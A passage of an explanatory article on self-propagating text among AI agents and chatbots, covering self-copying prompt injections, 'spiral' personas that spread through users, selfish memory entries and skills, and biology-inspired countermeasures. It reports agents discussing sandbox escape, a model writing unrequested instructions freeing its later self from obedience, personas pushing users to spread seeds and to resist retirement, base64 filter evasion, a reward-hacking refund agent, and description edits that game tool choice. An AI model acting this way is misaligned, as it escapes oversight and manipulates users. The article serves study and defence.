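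OpenAI responded by making self-reproduction one of the goals GPT-Red pursues when it attacks future models in training. OpenAI expects this exposure to make those models more resistant to such injections. Cross reports that outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write and send messages.

A similar attack worked in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Willison (2026) describes Håkon Måløy's finding that hidden instructions in a document could lead Copilot to copy them into a new document, which could then infect others without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published the attack, but Willison reports that no fix covered the whole class of attacks. Here R would also depend on people, because a document spreads the instructions only if someone uses it as source material for another.

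### Looking for spread on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak, is a natural place to look for any self-copying texts already spreading without researchers' help. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined a collection of its posts up to March 18, 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts for language about propagation, changing an agent's identity or overriding its instructions. A model then picked out about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts at a mind virus.

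The researchers looked for later posts that shared links, phrases or meanings with these. One or a few accounts had written most of the posts in each cluster that at first looked like successful spread. In the clearest case, the text was an invitation for agents to post in a particular forum and keep repeating the invitation. Seven accounts posting at regular intervals wrote most of the posts. Some other agents did repeat the invitation, but they stopped soon after the seven did, so R, the average number of new copies each copy led to, was apparently below 1.

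A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. It was popular with people, so owners may have told their agents to take part. Joining involved a command that overwrote the agent's identity and memory files, but agents other than the main promoter made fewer than ten posts containing the command.

The search could have missed texts that spread without using the chosen language. But an experiment on a local copy of Moltbook suggests that texts don't spread easily there. The researchers could breed posts that infected one agent, but none of the posts those agents then wrote infected another. Agents treated social media posts with suspicion, and when they did adopt a text, they diluted it with ideas from other posts. Only a hybrid version, which used a conventional program to overwrite the agent's files, made limited progress. Its transmission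 rate over one hop was about 60% with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, and it did not work with Haiku.

### A text that arose without an author

Agents sometimes set up unplanned channels for sharing text. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages from self-identified OpenAI agents on one public site. Prompts and ideas could spread from one agent to another through a channel like this, which is called horizontal transmission.

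OpenAI has reported one case in which unusual instructions arose without an attacker or a breeding program. Willison describes a model that was updating software during reinforcement learning and had to summarise its work to free space in its context window. The model added unrequested instructions to the summary, telling its later self that it was free from the roles that bind other chatbots and owed no obedience to companies or governments.

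The model then went back to work without mentioning the instructions, and a later summary left them out. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, and said that such additions were extremely rare and occurred in a training run separate from the one that produced the released model. The instructions had reached the model's next context but contained no request to preserve or repeat them. Instructions with such a request might have lasted longer, because the same model writes each summary after reading the previous one. No experiment has yet shown such instructions arising on their own.

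## Chatbot personas that spread through their users

People can also carry text from one chatbot to another. In 2025, thousands of users may have posted messages on behalf of chatbot characters that described themselves as awake, and some of these messages were meant to bring out more such characters. This is the best-documented candidate for a selfish component that spread without a designer. It is unclear whether copying made the characters common, because chatbots can also produce them without copied text.

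### What Lopez found

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), the researcher Adele Lopez read hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. Few of the accounts involved psychosis. More often, a user's chatbot had taken on a persona with a name and a quasi-religious interest in "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth. Lopez called these *spiral personas*.

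A typical case began in April 2025, when a user reported that their chatbot had "awakened". In May the user posted a manifesto by the persona on forums about AI sentience, and the user's earlier interests faded from the account. By June the pair, which users call a "dyad", had often started a project such as a forum, a website or a campaign for AI rights. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update by Lopez, estimates that about 30% of cases involved a project. By July the chatbot was sometimes writing almost every comment, and users pasted replies back and forth so that two personas could talk. The order and timing varied between cases.

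Two kinds of text helped the personas persist or spread. A *seed* is a short prompt that brings out a spiral persona in a new chat. User-persona pairs wrote seeds, tested them and posted them online. When Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, about half worked. A *spore* is a longer record of one persona, meant to let it continue in a new chat or on another model. Most spores were for personal use, though some users distributed them widely. Users moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

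Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Lopez found almost nothing like them before January 2025, then a few, then a sudden increase at the start of April. Lopez suspects that a March 27 update caused the increase, because the other proposed causes came after it had begun. The update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which many people blamed, came out in late April. ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, which users themselves credited, arrived on April 10, slightly too late unless OpenAI had been testing it earlier.

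### What public posts can't show

Lopez could study only people who posted, so the sample leaves out those who talked to a spiral persona in private and those who tried a seed and got nothing. Few users published the conversation in which their persona first appeared, so Lopez often had to infer which model was involved from circumstantial evidence. The users seemed unusually likely to take psychedelics or be interested in mysticism, but Lopez had no comparison group of other Reddit users. GPT-4o's role was large partly because the model was widely used. By Lopez's figures, it was answering about 65% of ChatGPT queries.

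Estimates of the total are rough. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's figure of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, or one for every 19,000 of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users that Lopez assumed. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, August 2026) says that no attempt to quantify the apparent spike of spring 2025 was yet available.

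The most important missing number is the share of cases that began with text from an earlier case. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 did. Each of these has one parent case, so the average case produced 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2 others, and copying raised the total only from 8,000 to 10,000. If 9,000 had begun with copied text, the average would be 0.9, and copying would have raised the total from 1,000 to 10,000. The evidence is mixed. In the few transcripts Lopez found, users had often started with a seed, but CivAI reports that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously.

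The retirement of GPT-4o doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI withdrew the model on August 7, 2025, and brought it back within days after protests. An OpenAI employee remarked that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Posts about the Spiral dropped sharply afterwards, according to a report in The Verge that TechRepublic cites, although about half of the accounts Lopez first recorded were still active. One would expect a drop if GPT-4o produced the personas by itself, but also if seeds were spreading and GPT-4o was the model most susceptible to them.

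### How the route might affect the harm

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026) asks what would follow if these patterns evolved like parasites. The replicator here is the pattern behind a persona, and the host that matters most is the human user. A parasite can often gain by taking more from its host, but it loses if the host dies or withdraws before passing it on. How much harm pays off therefore depends on the route:

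| Route | How the pattern gets copied | Harm to users that selection should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing relationship | The user keeps returning to the persona for weeks or months | Low, because the user has to stay well enough to continue |
| Posting online | The user posts seeds and messages for other people to find | Higher, because the user only has to function long enough to post |
| Training data | Developers train later models on the public text | Potentially highest, because the text remains whatever happens to the user |
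| AI to AI | Chatbots or agents exchange text directly | Unclear, because harm to humans no longer affects copying |

Douglas writes that, on the second route, people pay less attention to someone who is visibly unwell, but a dramatic breakdown can also attract attention to a text. The routes also differ in speed, since a daily post gets a response within hours, while text aimed at training data has to wait for the next model.

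The first route fits the theory least well, because a persona that stays with one user gets copied from session to session but reaches no new users. Such personas may be gentle simply because users abandon the unpleasant ones, which would favor personas that users keep rather than ones that spread.

Many manifestos were explicitly meant for the third route. Pollak and colleagues mention a case in which academics invented an eye condition and described it in two obviously bogus papers, and chatbots later told users that it was real. This suggests that a small amount of text can be enough for this route to work. But a newer model that talks about the Spiral may not have learned this from the manifestos. Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before the wave began.

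*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) illustrates a better way to look for this kind of inheritance. Sydney was the codename of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its odd behaviour became famous online. In the study, 12 models wrote 4,536 fables with either no system prompt, Sydney's original prompt, or a prompt that invoked Sydney only through what the models had learned in training. Researchers could do the same for spiral personas by comparing models trained before and after April 2025.

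### Douglas's predictions in December 2026

Douglas made four predictions and named one result that would count against strong selection. None of the predictions has been properly tested, because nobody has published a systematic comparison of spiral personas over time.

Douglas expected distinct variants suited to different routes of spread to appear within about a year, for instance some suited to long relationships and others to fast spread on Reddit. If the phenomenon still looked equally uniform in late 2026, with the same style, dynamics and kind of user, that would be evidence against strong selection. The limited evidence so far points towards uniformity. In August 2026, Pollak and colleagues still described imagery converging around the spiral, but they cite Lopez's 2025 post for this, so it may describe the earlier wave. Douglas also said that variants would take longer to diverge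 if the phenomenon stayed small, and it has apparently shrunk.

Douglas would also count it against the theory if a single persona spread by many routes, and at least some did. CivAI quotes a conversation between two personas that includes a plan with quotas for posts on X, Reddit and Medium and a request for recruits to paste a seed into several AI systems.

People built the clearest examples of new variants. Pollak's *Spiralware* surveys commercial products designed to produce spiritual or existential transformation, including astrology companions, "higher self" apps and imitations of famous gurus. One of them, The Architect, began as a free version of ChatGPT customised by an entrepreneur with about 700,000 Instagram followers, and later became a premium feature of a streaming service. These products differ because they were developed for a market, so they are little evidence of whether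 users' copying would have produced the same variety.

**Stable habits and changing symbols.** Features that help a pattern spread, such as asking for continuity, promoting AI rights and posting seeds, should persist. Spirals and alchemical symbols should drift, since they seem arbitrary. The spiral has remained prominent, which is slight evidence against this prediction. Douglas allowed that the spiral may be useful because of its associations with recursion and growth, which makes the prediction harder to refute.

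If developers suppress spiral personas, subtler ones that evade the filters should appear within months. Lopez had already found personas that conversed in base64, an encoding that most people can't read at sight, but this was before any known effort to filter them, so it isn't a response to one. Nobody has compared personas before and after a filter.

**Mild and severe cases, with fewer in between.** Testing this would require measuring harm in a representative sample of users. Public posts and psychiatric reports overrepresent dramatic cases, and a user with a quiet, pleasant relationship may never mention it. Lopez, who also lacked a representative sample, tried to write that most instances were harmless but "couldn't honestly say that".

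### Flattery and user demand

*Sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, can lead people into strange beliefs without any text passing between users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a user who always updates beliefs correctly on the evidence can become confident of something false. Neither restricting the chatbot to factual statements nor warning the user about sycophancy eliminated the effect.

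Real conversations show a similar progression. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes long exchanges in which flattery built up alongside talk of AI sentience. When one user brought articles that contradicted the chatbot's claims, the chatbot dismissed them. Some users also want to keep a chatbot after its company retires it. As GPT-4o's retirement approached, some began building replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

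Sycophancy can explain why a chatbot goes along with a user's mystical ideas, but not why so many different users ended up with the same symbols. A forum could separate the effects of sycophancy from those of selection for copying by removing seeds while the chatbot stayed the same. If new cases continued at the same rate among its members, copying through the forum would not be important. Retiring GPT-4o was the reverse experiment, because it removed the chatbot and left the seeds online.

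### Themes that were already in the models

The shared symbols may come from the models' training data. Readers of Lopez's post traced parts of the style to well before 2025. In March 2024, one of them had listed themes that recurred in earlier models' output, including dreams, webs, the void and recursion. CivAI found that GPT-4o would talk about the Spiral without a seed and with little encouragement. CivAI also mentions that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into spiritual themes. The viral persona that appeared in bred prompts likewise came mostly from how models write, not from selection.

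Long personal conversations could bring out these themes. TechRepublic describes an Anthropic study in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved several models away from their usual assistant persona. Coding conversations had much less effect.

If this explanation is right, a seed works like a prion, triggering a change that the model could already undergo. It may then not be a replicator, because differences between seeds may not carry over into their copies. An experimenter could test this with two seeds that differ in an arbitrary detail, such as a favourite symbol. Each seed would start a persona in a fresh chat, which would write a new seed for the next chat, and so on for ten rounds. If the two lines stayed different, the seeds would carry inherited information. If both lines converged on what the model writes without a seed, the seeds would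 only be triggers.

Spores are more likely to pass this test because they describe a particular persona in detail. One reader reported condensing long transcripts into a short text that restored the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, although reasoning models tended to abandon it. Only that reader judged whether the personas matched. Spores may therefore be better replicators than seeds, but most of their owners kept them private.

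### Belief

Some users may spread these texts because they think they are helping a conscious being. A reader of Lopez's post objected that calling this parasitism is like describing Christianity as a text that infects people and ignoring that Christians believe it. Another reader replied that the variants that spread well will make claims about sentience and rights whether or not those claims are true. The first reader answered that nobody can predict which variants will spread without knowing what persuades people.

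The two explanations are compatible, since belief could lead people to copy a text while selection determines which versions become common. The counterfactual test could show whether belief is enough, in which case sympathetic users should spread an equally convincing text just as far when it never asks for copies. Brinsa (2026) notes in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, so even sincere believers may have passed on few copies.

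### Planning by people or personas

Dyads deliberately designed and tested seeds, even if the wider phenomenon was not designed. It is less clear how much of the planning came from the personas. Lopez considered that the personas might be pursuing their own aims, since people with very different interests ended up posting about the same things, but thought it most likely that the parasitic behaviour was mostly unplanned and that the personas were typically not malicious. A few personas opposed Spiralism, apparently because their users did.

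Readers of *Persona Parasitology* argued that a biological parasite can improve only through mutation and selection, whereas an AI could work out what would persuade its audience and write that directly. One reader contrasted evolutionary parasites with "economic" ones, agents that choose parasitism as a tactic and could choose cooperation instead if it served their goals better.

Douglas replied that planning and selection can work together, as they do in human culture. For generations, people followed useful methods of preparing food without knowing why they worked. A single AI would probably consider only a few of the possible texts, while selection would act on all the versions in circulation. Douglas was very unsure about this.

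The response to a new filter could help distinguish planning from selection alone. A planner that knew about the filter could rewrite its text before losing any copies. Under selection alone, texts that evade the filter would become common only after the filter had removed their competitors, and many versions would fail first. Researchers would need to keep the failed versions, because the successful seeds would look much the same in either case.

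## Memory entries, skills and tool-use habits

A record in an agent's memory can multiply even if it contains no request for copies. The agent reads the record, does a new task the same way, and saves a record of what it did. This copying is part of the agent's normal work, whereas each new reader had to be persuaded to pass on the bred texts that agents kept in their identity files.

### How retrieval becomes copying

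Suppose an agent answers questions about hospital records by writing database queries. It once counted diabetes patients using the wrong table, and its memory store contains the question and the query. The copying then takes three steps:

1. Someone asks how many patients have asthma. The retrieval program searches the store for similar questions and puts the diabetes record into the prompt.
2. The agent treats the record as an example and writes a query that uses the same wrong table.
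3. The agent saves the new question and query.

The store now has two records with the wrong table, and a question about a third illness could bring up either one. Retrieval alone makes only a temporary copy, and it leads to a lasting one only because of the third step.

### Experience-following

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how closely agents follow their records of past tasks. One agent answered questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks on computer networks. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. The researchers call this *experience-following*.

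The correlation alone does not show imitation, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same tasks as before but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent saved its own results, either all of them or only those a language model approved, it fell further behind the corrected version as the run went on. Its mistakes were becoming examples for later mistakes, which Xiong and colleagues call *error propagation*.

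They also compared four rules for saving results. The table gives each agent's success rate:

| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

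Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks.

Nobody planted these mistakes, and they did get copied, but they were not selfish. The retrieval program compared tasks, not stored outputs, so a wrong query had no effect on how often the program retrieved it. The program retrieved it because the question stored with it resembled other questions.

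### A worked example

Suppose the retrieval program searches the text of the notes instead. Most notes give specific, useful advice. One, the selfish note, gives poor advice, but its wording is so general that it matches many tasks, and the program picks each copy of it twice as often as a copy of a useful note. The agent reads one note per task and, if the task succeeds, writes another copy of that note. Tasks succeed 90% of the time with a useful note and 60% of the time with the selfish one.

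Assume that each generation of notes replaces the last. The odds of the selfish note, meaning the number of selfish notes divided by the number of useful ones, then change by this factor each generation:

(2 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.9) = 1.33

If the selfish note makes up a share p of the store, it accounts for 2p / (1 + p) of retrievals. This determines how often tasks succeed:

| Generation | Selfish notes in the store | Tasks that succeed |
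|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 89% |
| 10 | 15% | 82% |
| 16 | 50% | 70% |
| 20 | 76% | 64% |

The selfish note spreads if its retrieval advantage exceeds 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. This is like Hickey's condition for a transposon, which can spread if 2(1 − c) exceeds 1. Here c is one third, because the selfish note leads to a third fewer successes than a useful one. Choosing at random among the relevant notes would shrink the retrieval advantage.

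How fast the odds grow depends on the assumption about generations. If old notes stay in the store and each round has only a tenth as many tasks as there are notes, the odds grow by about 3% in the first round instead of 33%, but the break-even point is still 1.5. If the agent saves a note after every task, including failures, success no longer matters and the odds double each generation.

All of this happens in one agent's store. The note could reach other agents only if they used the same store or received copies of its contents. A company that compared its agents might shut this agent down before that happened.

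### Agents that grade their own work

The example assumes that the agent knows whether it succeeded, but in practice agents often have to judge this for themselves. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. When retrieval favoured memories with high grades, the most overrated wrong answers tended to be reused the most.

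Suppose the agent in the worked example approves 41% of its failures and all of its successes. Useful notes then lead to a new copy 94% of the time and selfish ones 76% of the time. This generous grading lowers the retrieval advantage that the selfish note needs from 1.5 to 1.23. The note still needs some advantage because the agent approves failures less often than successes.

Wrong memories can also lead to more wrong memories. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this with a simple model:

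e = e₀ + κp

q = eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s]

- p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong.
- e is the agent's error rate, and e₀ is what it would be with no wrong memories.
- κ measures how strongly wrong memories increase errors.
- ℓ is the share of wrong answers that the agent approves, and s is the share of correct answers it approves.
- q is the share of newly trusted memories that are wrong.

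The store settles where q equals p. On a test of database queries, the researchers measured a κ of about 0.38. If e₀ is 0.3, ℓ is 0.41 and s is 0.9, feedback would raise the share of trusted memories that are wrong from about 16% to about 22%. The memory was still useful in the database test, where the self-grading agent answered 54.0% of questions correctly, compared with 52.4% without memory.

Reliable information about outcomes can limit how often bad memories are retrieved. *When to Forget* (2026) reports a simulation in which retrieval favoured memories with better track records. A few early favourites could have dominated retrieval, but a favourite lost its advantage when it led to failures. After 10,000 episodes, the memories' scores were about as accurate as with random retrieval. The simulated tasks didn't change over time, so it is unclear whether the result would hold if a memory's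 usefulness changed.

### Rules that return after deletion

Many agents also turn their records into general rules, such as "always check the cabinets first". Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it. While the rule was in use, the agent recorded actions that followed it, and it may later derive the same rule from those records, even if it never sees the old wording again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*.

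Wang and colleagues looked for this in agents that did household, shopping and science tasks in text simulations. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This fits their theory, but task difficulty could also explain it, because rules that agents use on difficult tasks would look harmful in every generation. The researchers did not report how many rules were in each group, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

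They also compared agents that stored their rules with agents that wrote rules for one task and then discarded them. Discarding was better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. Stored rules can do considerable harm, though this comparison can't separate the effect of inherited mistakes from the direct effect of reusing a bad rule.

In a smaller test, the researchers planted the rules. An agent solved 23% of 30 tasks with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. It therefore solved only about one fewer task with incorrect skills than with none, but replacing correct skills with incorrect ones would reduce the total by about six.

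### Unplanned drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use *misevolution* to mean harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. In one experiment, a programming agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% before this work to 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt, although nobody had put anything harmful in its memory. But the experiment measured the effect of the summaries as a whole, so it doesn't show that any one strategy became more common.

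In a second experiment, a simulated customer service agent ran for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, in the preceding ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

This retrieve-imitate-write loop could sustain itself, since each refund can earn another high rating for the agent to remember. Whether the habit is selfish depends on what the company selects for, as with a style that pleases an AI judge. If the company keeps the agents with the best ratings, the habit is reward hacking. If it keeps the agents that make the most money, the habit could spread within an agent's memory while making the company more likely to replace that agent, which is closer to meiotic drive. Shao and colleagues did not measure this spread directly,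 because they tracked the agent's answers to test questions rather than the number of refund records.

In a more controlled version, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which a harmful shortcut had worked well. Several leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but no model did so without the histories. The models therefore imitated records that contained no instructions.

Agents also reuse tools they have written. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a harmless first task gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second task involved a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these the tool itself was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. A security flaw can therefore be another hitchhiker, persisting because agents reuse the useful tool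 that contains it.

### Skill libraries

A skill influences its own use more than a record of a past task does, because its file contains a description that helps the agent decide whether to open it. A misleading description could therefore make agents use a skill that doesn't help.

Frequent use is indeed a poor sign of usefulness. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFlow*, gave 11 models 166 office and data tasks in 20 groups. A model started each group with no skills and revised its library after every task, using feedback on what it had got wrong. Four of the results show how much the effects varied:

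| Model | Tasks that used a skill | Success without skills | Success with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 62.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 85% | 52.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 12% | 45.2% | 44.6% |

GPT 5.3 Codex used skills most often and had the largest decline. The test had 166 tasks, so a change of this size could be due to chance. But other tests also suggest that self-written skills often don't help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered success by an average of 1.3 percentage points on the SkillsBench benchmark.

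Zhao and colleagues also found that mistakes in an early skill often carried over into later tasks. Most models could write skills, but they differed in how well they could detect and repair a bad one, which Claude Opus 4.6 did best. It solved only 51% of tasks when the researchers gave it the full history of its earlier work instead of skills, so its improvement did not come just from having more information.

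Repeated editing can also fill a skill file with useless material. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells in particular spreadsheets. Each repair had fixed a real failure and was then carried along with the rest of the file. Other edits overwrote useful advice. A file can grow this way without any selfish component if its editor adds more than it removes.

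Skill libraries have limited space, so their deletion rules also act as selection. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) tested a library that removed its least-used skills when it was full. As the agent moved between areas of mathematics, new skills displaced older ones, and its performance on algebra kept falling. Under this rule, a skill that agents open often will survive whether or not it helps, so an attractive description could be enough to keep it.

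Deleting skills according to their measured benefit would weaken that advantage, but small benefits are hard to measure. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a library that deletes skills this way. One skill it kept had a measured benefit of only 0.07 after 310 comparisons. The library also protected new skills, including any useless ones, until there was enough evidence to judge them, and at times it exceeded its intended size as a result.

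### Tool descriptions

Experiments show how much a tool's description can affect whether a model chooses it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools with the same function and inputs. They edited one tool's description and tested the pair in both orders, because models favour whichever tool comes first. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%.

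Adding a short claim about a tool's effectiveness had a similarly large effect. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of tests and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven to one. Some edits worked only on certain models. For example, mentioning a famous company made GPT-4.1 use a tool more often but hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B.

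Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, found that models chose unevenly among real, unedited tools. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts, and rotated the order in which models saw them. All seven models had clear favourites or strongly preferred tools near the top of the list. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the user's request, but the features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation.

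### From being chosen to being copied

Calling a tool doesn't make a new copy of its description, so a popular description is like a drive gene only if being chosen leads to more copies.

One possible route is a marketplace that ranks tools by use. More use would move a tool up the list, where more agents would see, install and choose it. Another is training on agents' logs. If agents choose a tool often, it appears in more of their logs, and a model trained on those logs may learn to prefer it. In that case the replicator is the habit of using the tool.

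Blankenstein and colleagues tested part of the second route. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on roughly 3.5 million tokens of text full of information about one language-identification tool. The model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and to 12.8% by the end. This was still below the 20% that an even split among the five tools would have given.

The experiments cover some links in these loops:

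| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The description affects how often agents choose the tool | Shown by Faghih and colleagues with edited descriptions |
| More use moves the tool up a list | Depends on the marketplace; not part of these experiments |
| A higher place in the list leads to more use | Shown by Faghih and colleagues with identical tools |
| More use puts the tool in more training data | Depends on which logs developers keep; not part of these experiments |
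| More training data about the tool leads to more use | Shown by Blankenstein and colleagues in one model, with planted text |

If every choice led to a copy, a description could spread quickly. In the test with GPT-4.1, the edited tool accounted for about 88% of correct uses. With k = 0.88, the equation for a drive gene gives the edited description a growth factor of about 1.76 per round while it is rare.

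Keeping only the logs of successful tasks wouldn't remove the edited tool's advantage. Two tools with the same function succeed equally often, so the edited one would still appear about seven times as often in the remaining logs. Even if it succeeded only 60% of the time and its rival 90%, it would appear about five times as often, as long as agents kept choosing it at the same rate.

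## Countermeasures that make copying fair

A selfish component spreads because something copies it more often than its usefulness justifies. Some defences remove that advantage from every component at once, so nobody has to find out which components are selfish. Organisms have several defences of this kind, each with a possible counterpart in AI systems:

| In organisms | In AI systems | Main cost | Tests in AI systems |
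|---|---|---|---|
| Fair meiosis gives both versions of a gene an even chance | Choose some memories at random | Less relevant memories | Planted useless memories |
| Recombination separates genes that help each other cheat | Vary which components work together | Breaks up good combinations | Simulated hitchhikers |
| Selection meets each gene alongside many others | Remove a component and compare results | Extra runs | Agents' performance on tasks |
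| Many genes build the copying machinery | Stop components from editing the copying program | The system can't improve that program | Eurisko's protected code |
| Organelles come from one parent, and a body starts as one cell | Start each agent from one clean copy | Agents lose what they learned | Restarts in repeated training |

### Fair meiosis and random retrieval

In the model of meiotic drive, k is the share of a carrier's offspring that get the driver. Fair meiosis sets k to one half, and the change in the driver's frequency becomes:

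Δp = −sp²(1 − p) / (1 − sp²)

Once copying is fair, selection between organisms makes a harmful gene rarer, while a harmless one (s = 0) changes in frequency only by chance.

*On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation* (Úbeda and Haig, 2005) describes the standard explanation of why selection on most genes favours fair inheritance. A gene next to a driver is usually inherited with it, so it gains by making the drive stronger. A gene on another chromosome shares equally in the driver's gains and its rival's losses. These cancel, leaving only the harm to the organism. Most genes are on a different chromosome from any given driver.

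But fair meiosis can lower average fitness. Suppose organisms with two different versions of a gene have a fitness of 1 and all others have 0.5. If both versions are equally common, fair meiosis gives half of the offspring two copies of the same version, and average fitness is 0.75. If all sperm carried one version and all eggs the other, average fitness would be 1. In Úbeda and Haig's model, genes that bias transmission in this way can invade a fair population, which makes it harder to explain why fair meiosis is so common.

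The equivalent in a memory store is to choose some notes at random from the relevant ones. In the earlier memory example, the retrieval program picks each copy of a selfish note twice as often as a useful note, and the selfish note spreads if this advantage exceeds 1.5. If a share r of the draws is random, the advantage of a rare selfish note is:

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 − r

The selfish note therefore declines only if more than half of all draws are random. A smaller share can still limit it, because useful notes get a growing share of their copies from random draws as the selfish note becomes common. If r is between one third and one half, the selfish note settles at 1/r − 2 of the store, which is 50% when r is 0.4 and 22% when r is 0.45.

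These figures apply only if the agent detects its failures. With the generous self-grading described earlier, the break-even advantage is only 1.23, so about 77% of draws would have to be random. If the agent saves a note after every task, even completely random retrieval would stop the selfish note from spreading but would not make it decline.

Random draws also bring up less suitable notes. A common compromise favours memories that the agent has rarely tried, as *RetroAgent* (2026) does. *MEMOIR* (2026) gives each memory a bonus proportional to 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of past retrievals. The bonus therefore falls by about 29% after the first retrieval, whether or not the memory helped. This limits the attention that one useless entry gets. But each new copy of a self-copying note would start with the full bonus, unless the program counted all the copies together.

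*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a bonus on operating-system tasks, with a memory store in which 10% of the starting entries were useless. The existing system raised the scores of memories that were in the prompt when a task succeeded. Over ten rounds, useless entries received an average of 7.2 undeserved score increases with the bonus and 3.7 without it. The success rate in the last round was 78.4% with the bonus and 79.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

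Yang and colleagues did better by giving each task only four memory slots: its most efficient success, its first success after a failure, its most helpful failure and its latest failure. Useless entries then got 2.4 undeserved increases, and the success rate reached 82.0%. Fixing the number of slots also limits how many copies of a note can accumulate.

### Recombination and shuffled partners

Many drivers depend on at least two genes, a killer that destroys rival sperm and a resistance gene that protects the driver's own. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, can separate them. Suppose a male has both genes on one chromosome and neither on the other, and the killer destroys all sperm without resistance. If recombination separates the genes in a share x of the sperm, every surviving sperm has the resistance gene, but only a share 1 − x has the killer too. For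 the killer, therefore:

k = 1 − x

The killer gets into all surviving sperm when x = 0, but only half of them when x = 0.5, the highest possible value, where it has no advantage. The resistance gene still benefits, so it can spread without the killer and leave fewer sperm that the killer can destroy.

Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, showed that selection favours genes that increase recombination, because recombination breaks up drive systems. Haig (2010), in *Games in Tetrads*, adds that these genes must be unlinked to the driver, so that they share the harm it does but not its advantage. Selection also favours inversions that lock a driver's killer and resistance genes together. Haig describes this as a race, and the t haplotype in mice, with its inversions, shows that the driver can win.

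More recombination doesn't always make copying fairer. Some drivers could attack whichever spore is in a particular position, such as the "sister" from which they separated in the last cell division. The sister also carries the driver if no crossover occurs between the driver and the centromere, where the cell attaches to the chromosome to pull it, but exactly one crossover there always gives the sister the rival version of the gene, making it an ideal target. The rival is safest when it is equally likely to be in each of the other three spores. In some of Haig's models, selection on unlinked genes shifts crossovers in ways that make the driver more common.

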